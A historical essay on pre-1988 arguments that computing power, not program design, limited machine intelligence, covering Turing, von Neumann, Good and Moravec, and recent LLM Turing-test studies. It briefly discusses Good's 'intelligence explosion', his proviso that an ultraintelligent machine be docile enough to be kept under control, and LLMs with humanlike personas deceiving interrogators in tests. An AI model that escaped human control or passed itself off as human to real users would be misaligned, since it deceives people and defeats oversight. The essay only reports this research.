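# Raw computing power arguments for machine intelligence before 1988

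## What the raw power argument claims, and the terms it needs

The raw power argument is that hardware capacity limits machine intelligence more than program design does. A few researchers made all or part of this argument between the late 1940s and 1987, while most of the field worked on better programs. The British mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much storage a thinking machine would need. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, compared computers with nervous systems and concluded that the computers were far too weak. Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, wrote equations for what would happen once machines could do computer science. These researchers disagreed on many points, including whether hardware was the main problem.

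The dispute is about why programs do badly at tasks such as finding the edges of a block in a photograph, following an English sentence or planning a route across a room. Either the machine is too small for the job or the program is wrong, and the failure alone does not show which. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, pointed out that computers had become vastly more capable in thirty years while human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever. In his essay of the same year, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he blamed the field's disappointing progress on a shortage of computing power, putting computers a factor of a million below the human nervous system even after this growth. The same record can also be read as evidence that capacity hardly matters, since such a large increase had brought so little progress.

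The opposite diagnosis, that the main obstacle is programming, is as old as the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues made it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the plan for the 1956 workshop from which Solomonoff and many others date the modern field. They granted that existing speeds and memories might be too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but wrote that the major obstacle was their own inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. McCarthy still held this view two decades later. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he thought that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would get there even with a billion times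 the power. Yet he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

Whether the hardware is powerful enough may also depend on the task. In *ripples and puddles*, a 2000 essay, Moravec conceded that it might plausibly be enough for reasoning. For sensing he found the idea "preposterous", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second and a machine has to process that data whatever program it runs.

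### Four claims under one name

Writers on both sides often ran together four claims that can be true or false separately:

- A machine needs some minimum capacity before any program can make it intelligent. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made this claim, as did Moravec.
- A particular capacity is enough, once somebody has written the right program. This was Turing's claim.
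- Speed can replace knowledge, so that a fast machine with a crude program does the work of a slow machine with a clever one. Moravec made this claim.
- Better machines speed up their own improvement. Moravec sketched the idea in a paragraph, and Solomonoff gave it equations.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A single program that did the work on a smaller machine would refute a proposed minimum, and McCarthy's remark about present computers is in effect a prediction that somebody would write one. No number of failed programs can refute the claim that a given capacity is enough, because the next program might succeed. An experimenter can measure how much speed is needed to replace a given amount of knowledge on one task, but the result may not hold for another. A theory of self-accelerating progress describes how fast progress happens and leaves open how much is still needed.

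Turing, Solomonoff and Moravec differed on what stood in the way of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing judged that a fairly modest amount of storage would be enough and expected engineers to supply it, so he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming". Solomonoff thought a machine must at least match the brain's computing capacity, and expected machines to accelerate computing, but the bottleneck that worried him most was the lack of a general theory of problem solving. The full raw power argument consists of the claims that intelligence requires a minimum computing capacity, that existing machines fall well short of it, and that good programs will come fairly easily once machines reach it. Moravec made the last of these claims in his case for brute force, and he was the only one of the three to say that a shortage of computing was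 holding the field back.

### Program, storage and speed

Turing divided a digital computer into three parts. The store holds the data and the instructions, the executive unit carries out individual operations such as multiplying two numbers, and the control keeps the operations in the right order. Writing the instructions is called programming, and replacing them lets the same hardware do a different task.

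Because of this arrangement, Turing explained, a digital computer with enough storage can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, provided somebody programs it to do so. The whole dispute rests on this property, called universality. Speed aside, nobody needs to build a new machine for a new kind of computation. Computers then differ in how much they can store and how fast they run, so whether a machine is big enough becomes a question with a numerical answer.

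The line between program and hardware is less sharp in practice, because the same computation can run through layers of software or directly in circuits. Moravec estimated that a program in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI laboratories, ran 10 to 100 times slower than efficient machine code, and circuits built for the one task would have been faster still. But the Lisp program took the least human labour to write, so researchers who used it were trading computing power for programming effort.

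Storage capacity is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a machine can hold. Turing defined it as the base-two logarithm of the number of states the machine can be in. His toy example, a wheel with three positions, has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A hundred sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, can hold 10^150,000 different texts, or roughly 500,000 bits. The logarithm is convenient because joining two machines multiplies their numbers of states but adds their capacities.

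Speed is the number of steps a machine completes in a given time. A machine that is too slow gives its answer late, whereas one with too little storage may not be able to hold the problem at all, unless the program keeps fetching pieces from a drum or disk, which takes more time. Slowness can also make a machine fail outright. In the imitation game, Turing's test of thinking, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. A machine that took a week over each reply would lose.

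The usual unit of speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. It is a rough unit because one machine's instruction may do several times the work of another's. The VAX-11/780, a common laboratory computer around 1980, was called a 1 MIPS machine because it performed like an IBM computer with that rating, but it executed about 500,000 instructions a second, according to notes at Edinboro University. Moravec devised his own measure, compute power, which is expressed in bits per second and depends on how unpredictably a system changes state.

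A serial computer carries out its instructions one after another, while a parallel computer has many processors working at once. In *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* (1988), Tucker and Robertson distinguished two ways of dividing work among these processors. The first is to find parts of a program that can run independently and give each to a different processor, but such parts are hard to find and even harder to synchronise. The second is to have every processor perform the same operation on its own piece of data, such as one pixel of an image, which works best when there is a lot of data. Solomonoff favoured parallel machines partly because the brain is one, and partly because he thought they were the cheapest way to match its capacity.

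### Search, heuristics and expert systems

Much early AI was essentially search. A program that plays a game, proves a theorem or makes a plan lists the choices open to it, then the choices that would follow each of those, and so on, forming a search tree. If every position in a simple game offers three moves, the tree has a branching factor of 3. A ply is one move by one player, so there are 3 possible positions after one ply, 9 after two, 27 after three and 81 at a depth of four ply. The program scores the 81 end positions and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available, until it has a value for each of the three moves it could make now.

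Each further ply triples the number of end positions, so a machine three times as fast looks only one ply deeper. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. The Dartmouth proposal dismissed trying all possible answers in order as inefficient. Turing saw the same difficulty in logic, where the rules permit a very large number of steps at every stage. All of these steps are sound, but the choice among them separates a "brilliant" reasoner from a "footling" one.

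A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making that choice, usually right and sometimes wrong. If a program uses one to discard the least promising of the three moves at every position, the 81 end positions shrink to 16. The reduction grows with depth, but so does the risk of discarding the move that begins the best line of play. Selective search examines only the moves that built-in knowledge marks as plausible. Full-width or brute-force search examines every legal move to a given depth, leaving out only those that provably cannot change the result. For this small game, the claim that speed can replace knowledge means that a machine fast enough to score all 81 positions will play at least as well as a slower one with the knowledge to pick out 16.

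Moravec also described limiting the combinatorial explosion by dividing a problem into parts and solving each separately, which requires little knowledge of the subject. A designer choosing among three options for each of twelve parts faces 531,441 combinations. If the designer instead settles four subassemblies of three parts each, one at a time, each has 27 combinations, for a total of 108, plus some work on how the subassemblies fit together. The resulting design is clumsier than the best possible one.

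Other researchers worked on knowledge-based AI, in which people write the relevant facts and rules into the program. Its best-known form is the expert system, whose performance, as Solomonoff described it, depends less on general principles than on many facts about a particular field. The builders typically interview specialists and write down what they learn as facts and if-then rules, and the program links the rules together to reach a conclusion. Knowledge-based AI can also be combined with powerful hardware. Solomonoff described Japan's "fifth generation" computer project as an attempt to put a large number of expert systems into one very large, very fast machine.

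### A scale of machines

Four computers give an idea of the sizes involved. The earliest is the Manchester Mark 1, which the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1* dates from 1949 to the summer of 1950. Turing gave the storage of "the machine now working at Manchester" as about 165,000 bits, which is probably too high for the Mark 1. Its engineers, Williams and Kilburn (1951), reported 5,120 bits on cathode ray tubes and 40,960 on a magnetic drum. According to the university's history, the drum eventually grew to as many as 47 tracks of 2,560 bits, or about 120,000 bits. Turing's breakdown of 64 drum tracks and eight tubes fits the successor Ferranti delivered in February 1951. Williams and Kilburn reported eight tubes for that machine, and Our Computer Heritage puts its usual drum size at 64 tracks. The Ferranti machine took 1.2 milliseconds for an addition and ran nearly twice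 as fast as the Mark 1.

Moravec's unit of comparison was the KA-10, the model of Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10 that Stanford's AI laboratory used. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (1978), by Bell, Kotok and colleagues, who made the machine, gives a first delivery in September 1967 and an average speed of 0.38 MIPS. The figures for the VAX-11/780 come from the Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer*. Those for the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 65,536 very simple processors, come from Tucker and Robertson, who worked for its manufacturer.

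| Machine | Storage (bits) | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Mark 1 (1950) | 46,000 to 125,000 | about 0.0004 |
| KA-10 (about 1970) | 9.4 million | about 0.4 |
| VAX-11/780 (about 1980) | 8.4 million or more | 1 (nominal) |
| Connection Machine CM-1 (1986) | 268 million | about 2,000 |

Over the whole period, speed grew about five-million-fold and storage a few thousand-fold. The Connection Machine's speed, however, is for 32-bit additions with every processor busy. A single processor did only about 40,000 additions a second, roughly a tenth of the KA-10's instruction rate, so a task that had to proceed one step at a time would have run more slowly on the newest machine than on one from the 1960s.

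The small gap between the KA-10 and the VAX matters more for the dispute than the large totals. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argued that the power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became cheaper, but spending on each machine fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 for minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 for workstations after that. Moravec was defending a position, and 1 MIPS is a round figure, but the VAX's price of $120,000 to $160,000 fits his account. If he was right, most researchers never got to see how their programs would perform on a machine a thousand times faster. He named computer chess as the major exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines.

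## Turing's estimates of the storage a thinking machine needs, 1947–1951

Turing paid more attention to the size of a machine's store than to its speed. His *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, gives storage figures for both a computer and a brain. The computer was the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory but nobody had yet built. The philosopher Jack Copeland published the talk in *The Essential Turing* (2004), together with Turing's reports and radio broadcasts on machine intelligence.

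The ACE design called for about 200 tubes of mercury, each five feet long. Each tube stored 1,024 bits as pulses of sound, which a circuit picked up at the far end and fed back in at the start. Together the tubes held about 200,000 bits, which Turing guessed was about the size of a minnow's memory. He put the human brain's memory at around 10 billion bits, fifty thousand times as much. But he thought most of this probably went on visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" uses, so he hoped for real progress with a few million bits, especially in a narrow field such as chess.

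Turing did not explain how he arrived at 10^10 bits. One bit per nerve cell would give that figure, and in a BBC discussion in January 1952 he equated a computer's half a million digits with half a million nerve cells. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, another participant, said that estimates of the number of cells in the brain ranged from 10 to 15 billion. Neither man offered evidence that a cell stores one bit, and John von Neumann and I. J. Good later based their comparisons on other assumptions.

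Turing put storage first because of universality. A universal machine imitates another machine by reading a description of it from the store. A more complicated machine needs a longer description, but the circuits that read it can stay the same. Turing told the mathematicians that storage was therefore the "more fundamental requirement". Speed would make a machine commercially valuable, but without a large store it could do only rather trivial things.

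Large stores were also hard to build. The fastest kind then known used two valves for every bit, and Turing estimated that storing one ordinary novel that way would cost many millions of pounds. Mercury tubes were cheaper, but a digit could be read only when it reached the end of its tube, after an average wait of about half a millisecond.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the laboratory in 1948, Turing repeated that memory capacity "more than anything else" determines how complex a machine's behaviour can be. He listed a desk calculator at 90 bits, the American ENIAC at 600 when it ran a fixed program without punched cards, and the Manchester prototype at 1,100 as of July 1948. The planned capacity of the ACE had fallen to 60,000 bits, so the largest machine on his list was further from the brain in capacity than it had been in the lecture.

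Turing also used these numbers to answer sceptics who said that machines could only repeat themselves. He argued that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, nearly all of which had almost no memory. In the 1950 paper he went further and wrote that saying a machine cannot behave in many different ways is just saying that it cannot have much storage.

### The 1950 estimate

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* contains his best-known figure. Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he inclined to the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, and again assigned most of the storage to visual memory. Because a typed conversation makes little use of visual memory, he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10^9 bits, at least if the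 machine's human rival was blind.

| | Bits, according to Turing |
|---|---|
| Manchester machine (1950) | 174,380 |
| Store practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 |
| Imitation game | at most about 10^9 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 |
| Human brain | 10^10 to 10^15 |

By Turing's estimate, a machine that could pass for a person in conversation would need about half the storage needed to hold the *Britannica*. That was nearly 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had, but only a hundred times what he thought engineers could already build. He allowed fifty years for them to reach it.

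The weak point is Turing's choice of 10^10 bits for the brain's storage capacity. His figure of 10^9 bits for the machine is a tenth of that, which leaves a comfortable margin if the fraction used for thinking really is very small. A tenth of 10^15, the high end of the range, would be 10^14 bits, a hundred thousand times more. Turing gave no argument for preferring the low end, or for how much of the brain he assigned to visual memory. He openly described his beliefs as conjectures, and defended stating them by saying that conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

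Turing's next public figure is hard to reconcile with the 10^9 bits he gave in 1950. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, he said that imitating anything as complicated as the human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. If he meant storage, that is only about 17 million bits. But he may have meant physical size, since he added that a machine no larger than the Manchester computer would do if storage techniques improved enough. Either way, this is a minimum, and the 1950 figure is his only estimate of how much would be enough.

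### Who would fill the store

A store of a billion bits is useless until something fills it, so the storage estimate was also an estimate of work. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

With 250 working days a year, the total drops to 750 million, which is still close enough for such a rough estimate. Turing specified that nothing could go into the wastepaper basket. The estimate also holds only if the sixty workers know what to write.

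Turing thought that working out what to program would be harder than providing enough storage, so he called the problem mainly one of programming, as the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop would a few years later. In the 1951 talk he compared the programmer to a man on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars, who has too little paper and would not know what to write even if he had enough. The shortage of paper is a technical or financial problem, but Turing considered the man's ignorance of his subject more fundamental.

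After calculating the labour needed to program an adult mind, Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed programming a child's mind instead. He thought an adult mind resulted from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. Only the initial state would need programming. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism was slight enough for a programmer to write something like it fairly easily. Teaching would fill the blank sheets, and he assumed as a first approximation that this would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

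Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a change to correct it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

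The child machine needs as much storage as before, but less of its program has to be written by hand. Whether this saves labour depends on how quickly a teacher can get information into the machine. Turing considered training by reward and punishment, but saw that a pupil who receives nothing else can learn no more than roughly one bit per signal. To put 10^9 bits into a machine this way over twenty years, a teacher would have to reward or punish it more than once a second, day and night. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, for instance a symbolic language in which the teacher could state facts and give orders.

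Turing had already tried a simple version on paper. His 1948 report described a machine whose table of instructions was full of gaps. When the machine reached a gap, it made a random choice and recorded it as a tentative entry. A pain signal erased all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. He organised one such machine into a universal computer after giving it an imaginary external memory of 2^32 bits, about four times the store he later thought sufficient for the imitation game.

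But Turing's method was nothing like teaching. He first watched the machine for some thousands of steps until he could reconstruct its internal table, then worked out which entries he wanted, and only then used pain and pleasure to set them. He called this "perhaps a little disappointing". The 1950 paper mentions a child machine that learned a few things by too unorthodox a method, and Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, takes this to refer to these experiments. In the 1952 discussion, Turing said that his machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. The idea therefore had very little experimental support when he proposed it as the way to avoid fifty years of programming.

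### Whether the machines were already fast enough

Turing thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because their parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called this a "margin of safety" that could absorb losses of speed elsewhere. In 1951 he again said that existing machines might well be fast enough, though they probably lacked enough storage.

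The comparison is between one machine part and one nerve cell. A brain has billions of cells that can work at the same time, while a computer of 1950 was serial and most of its store held digits until the control fetched them. Digits in the ACE were a microsecond apart, so a nerve cell a thousand times slower would act about once a millisecond. The Ferranti machine took 1.2 milliseconds to do an addition. By a rough calculation, it would need about 139 days to represent one millisecond of the brain's activity if it spent a single addition on each of ten thousand million cells. If only one cell in a thousand mattered for conversation, it would still need more than three hours.

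This is what copying a brain cell by cell would require, which Turing did not propose to do. He wanted a program that gave the right answers, and such a program might consult only a small part of its store for each reply, as a reader looks up one article in an encyclopaedia. His claim about speed could be true of that kind of program, but not of one that had to go through its whole store. At a microsecond per digit, one pass through 10^9 bits takes nearly 17 minutes, and Turing's game was to last five. Nobody had the program, so nobody knew which kind it would be, and the thousandfold speed advantage of a single machine part does not help to decide.

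By 1952 Turing sounded less sure. In the BBC discussion, Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought him to Manchester, said he could write a routine for perfect chess in an hour or two if he did not mind waiting thousands of millions of years for the move. Newman also thought it most unlikely that engineers would ever make machines more than a thousand or two times faster. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty. He took some comfort in knowing that brains do these things in a reasonable time. But brains have ten thousand million cells working together, so their speed does not show that a machine taking one step at a time could be fast enough.

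### The prediction for 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Some writers have misreported this as a prediction that machines would deceive people 70 per cent of the time, but Turing's figure implies at least 30 per cent. He was much more cautious about a test with no questions barred, and told Newman in 1952 that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance.

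By 2000 computers had the storage Turing had predicted, but no program played the imitation game as well as he had expected. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary personal computers had hard disks of that size in the early 1990s and about that much working memory by 2000. In January 2000 Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test with a cash prize. According to Copeland's account in *The Essential Turing*, the judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Copeland thinks the format was unfair to the machines, because the judges met the contestants one at a time and were determined not to be fooled. Even so, the result was far below Turing's prediction that machines would fool interrogators about 30 per cent of the time.

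In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen reported a public online test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real humans. The interrogator talked to one hidden partner, whereas Turing's game has two. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen used Turing's arrangement in two randomised, preregistered tests on separate groups of people. Each interrogator held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person.

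| System | Interrogators chose the machine as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both did far better than Turing's 70 per cent mark required, about 25 years after his date. ELIZA, one of the two baseline systems, missed the 30 per cent Turing asked for by only seven points. It is a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, and it needs a tiny fraction of 10^9 bits. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that participants had judged mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits, so a machine can do fairly well in a five-minute test without storing half an encyclopaedia.

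The systems that passed were much bigger than Turing expected. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Even at one bit each, they would take up about 400 times the storage Turing estimated. In the usual 16-bit form, they take up about 6,500 times as much.

The difference in speed is larger still. To produce one word or piece of a word, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or about 800 billion operations. It is therefore the kind of program that has to go through everything it knows, and at Ferranti's 1.2 milliseconds an operation, each word or piece would take about thirty years. On modern hardware the model can answer too quickly to pass for a person, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) delayed every model's messages.

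This evidence counts against the claim that the speed of 1950 machines would be enough, at least for any method that has worked so far, but it doesn't refute the claim that 10^9 bits of storage are enough.

Turing was more accurate about how the store would get its contents. His sixty workers, writing one digit per parameter at a thousand digits a day, would have needed some 18,000 years to produce LLaMa. Instead, a training program adjusted the parameters until the model could predict text, which is much nearer to educating a child machine than to programming an adult one. Turing had assumed about as much teaching as a human child gets, but Meta used trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

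## Von Neumann's and Good's comparisons of brain and machine, 1958–1965

Turing compared brains with machines mainly by how much they could store, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann counted their working parts and compared the parts' speed, size and energy use. He had helped modify the design of the ENIAC and then built a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study, trying to imitate some of the brain's known operations. Yale invited him to lecture on the subject in 1956, but he fell ill with cancer and died in February 1957 before finishing the manuscript. Yale published it in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

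### Neurons against vacuum tubes and transistors

Von Neumann treated the neuron, or nerve cell, as a switch. It receives pulses from other cells through junctions called synapses and, in the simplest case, fires a pulse when enough of them arrive at about the same time. A cell that needs two simultaneous pulses acts as a logical "and", and a cell that needs only one acts as an "or". Vacuum tubes and transistors do the same job in a computer, so he could compare them with neurons one for one.

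| | Neuron | Machine part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per action | about 10^-2 s | 10^-7 to 10^-6 s | machine, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Volume | 10^-7 cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ (transistor) | brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power | 10^-9 watts | 0.1 watts (transistor) | brain, by at least 10^8 |
| Number | 10^10 | 3,000 to 30,000 in a large computer | brain, by about 10^6 |

The figures for volume and power come from dividing the brain's volume of one litre and power of ten watts by ten billion cells. The figure for speed depends on which time one measures. A pulse crosses a synapse and sets off the next cell within a few tenths of a millisecond, but the cell then needs about 15 milliseconds before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann thought the longer time was the fairer measure.

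Von Neumann divided the brain's advantage in size by the machine's advantage in speed and concluded that nerve tissue performs about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the same volume of machinery. This ratio measures efficiency, so it doesn't show whether a computer could match the whole brain. His own figures put their total rates surprisingly close. Ten billion neurons acting once every 15 milliseconds perform about 7 × 10^11 actions a second. A computer with 30,000 transistors, each switching ten million times a second, would perform 3 × 10^11, nearly half as many.

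But a serial computer keeps few of its switches usefully busy at any moment. Von Neumann also warned that the neuron might be too coarse a unit to count. If a cell's response depends on which of its synapses the pulses reach, one should count synapses instead, which would raise the brain's total by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Slow, imprecise and parallel

Von Neumann expected an efficient brain, with its many slow parts, to do as many things as possible at once, and an efficient computer, with its few fast parts, to do them more or less one at a time. He did not think designers could freely substitute one arrangement for the other. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so they have to wait however many processors are available. A serial machine that takes over a parallel job has to store each result until it reaches the step that uses it, so it would need more memory than a brain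 doing the same work. Large computers of the time held only 10^5 to 10^6 bits.

The brain is also imprecise. A nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, usually 50 to 200 times a second, which von Neumann estimated gives a precision of two or three decimal places. Computers carried ten or twelve, because each step of a long calculation magnifies the errors of the steps before it. A brain with only two or three could not complete such a calculation, so he concluded that it must work in short chains of steps, with many cells active in parallel at each step. The retina, for example, reorganises an image in only three successive synapses. Signalling by frequency is more reliable, because a lost pulse changes the frequency only slightly, while a missing pulse in a digital number can turn it into nonsense.

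A serial machine must use much of its speed to do in sequence what the brain does simultaneously. It also needs a program, and the brain's anatomy provides little guidance for writing one. Von Neumann thought the "language" the brain computes in must differ considerably from the mathematics people consciously use.

### The memory estimate of 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Von Neumann's estimate of the brain's memory capacity takes four steps:

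- A typical receptor, a cell that responds to stimuli such as light or pressure, takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second. He counted each as one bit.
- He assumed that all 10^10 nerve cells act as receptors, some for the outside world and some for conditions inside the body. The total input is then 14 × 10^10 bits a second.
- A life of 60 years lasts about 2 × 10^9 seconds.
- Nothing is ever forgotten, so the memory has to hold the whole input.

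14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

The last assumption puts the result far above Turing's range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits. One second of input is 1.4 × 10^11 bits, near the bottom of that range, and two hours come to about 10^15 bits, the top of the range. Keeping sixty years of input instead of two hours multiplies the total by 280,000. Von Neumann mentioned "some evidence" that impressions leave the centre of attention without being erased, but he did not describe that evidence.

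Treating every cell as a receptor also inflates the total, because it counts a signal twice when one cell passes it to another. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes the figure as an estimate of all the impulses conducted in the brain during a lifetime, which is almost certainly larger than the true capacity. Other estimates assume that each of the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synapses stores a few bits, which puts them close to the top of Turing's range.

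At 2.8 × 10^20 bits, the brain would have to store 28 billion bits for every nerve cell. Von Neumann could accept this because he doubted that the cells were the main store. The ENIAC had 22,000 vacuum tubes but could hold only a few hundred bits of working numbers in them. Later computers held up to a million bits with about 10,000 tubes or transistors, because they stored the bits in other devices, such as magnetic cores. Von Neumann suspected that the brain also had a separate kind of memory, but admitted that people knew no more about its nature or location than the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm.

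He also thought that the brain's lead over computers in memory was not unreasonably larger than its lead in working parts. But by his numbers, the brain had about a million times as many working parts as a large computer and hundreds of trillions of times as much memory.

### The hardware Good thought necessary

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, wanted to know what it would take to build a machine more intelligent than any human. He expected it to be "ultraparallel", with a vast network of artificial neurons.

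In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at IBM, Good (1959) gave economy as one reason for a brain to keep a reasonable proportion of its neurons active at any time, instead of reserving one neuron for each concept. He compared the brain to a library card on which each subject is a pattern of punched holes and several patterns overlap. Such a card can take the greatest variety of patterns when about half its holes are punched. He also saw an advantage in wiring the network partly at random, because a large enough random network would contain every network its builders could need, and so might solve some design problems "by simply evading them".

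In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, about a million times the rate of a neuron. A serial machine that fast could do the work of at most a million neurons. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about five billion, each with thousands of synapses, so the machine would still be too slow by a factor of at least 5,000.

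Good thought that nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already store that many without much difficulty, but that finding the right one quickly was harder. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs that might be associated, and a serial machine has to work through long lists of them. He also argued that nerves conduct too slowly for the brain to search its memory mainly in this way, so it must try many possibilities at once.

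Good recognised that the case for parallel hardware was not conclusive. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may perform many of its operations only to guard against errors. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations, and Good thought it "just possible" that such a machine could do without ultraparallel working.

Good also believed that "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He thought a well-designed machine of about 10^9 components could perhaps be taught to be ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed one might be equally good with about 10^13, ten thousand times as many. He gave no calculation for either figure. His view resembles the claim that speed can replace knowledge, but with more components instead of more speed. But he did not think size could replace design altogether. In the theory of the brain that he adopted,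 a concept is a large group of neurons firing together. Unless some connections inhibit firing, each group spreads until it fills the cortex, and the network ends up with only one concept, however large it is.

### His costs and dates

Good calculated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide so much. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good used this sum as a unit of money. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, but that its builders would probably raise no more than a thousandth of one, or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, this was $280 million, enough for about 0.3 per cent of the neurons.

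His other forecasts were cheaper. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected past predictions about AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes several of them:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided it came within a century. He suggested $100 million for a machine good enough to design a better one.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost between $50 million and $5 billion.
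- In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.
- In 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

The century ended without one.

In the 1962 essay, as Muehlhauser quotes it, Good thought the task manageable because only about a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby were spent in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. The argument assumes that stages that took evolution longer will be harder for engineers, and that money can pay for most of the progress from lizard to human. By 1965 Good expected most of the struggle to lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape,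 which leaves a much smaller gap for extra hardware to close.

### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

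B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build one, doubling the cost would give them an ultraintelligent machine. He also reported in the same paper that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, which casts doubt on this strong claim about hardware. Good remarked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, but if none are, adding neurons is not enough to produce ultraintelligence.

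Even if the first ultraintelligent machine can improve its own design, the improvements may shrink at each round. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the missing quantity as the return on intelligence reinvested in making more intelligence. He compared the process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average. Progress would likewise die out if each equal gain in performance needed several times more computing, as each extra ply does in a full-width game search. If returns stay high and the machine can reinvest them without waiting for new chip factories, progress could be extremely fast. Good gave no figure for these returns, and Solomonoff's 1985 equations had to assume one.

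Good gave no figure for memory in bits, but his assumptions allow a rough one for comparison. He assumed that a ten-second sentence involves about twenty successive concepts, and in the 1959 lecture he put the new information in each concept at ten bits at most. At 200 bits each, ten million statements come to 2 × 10^9 bits.

| | Turing | Von Neumann | Good | Reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
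| Speed of a machine part relative to a neuron | 10^3 | 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^6 | Von Neumann included the neuron's full recovery time; Good was predicting the computers of 1980 |
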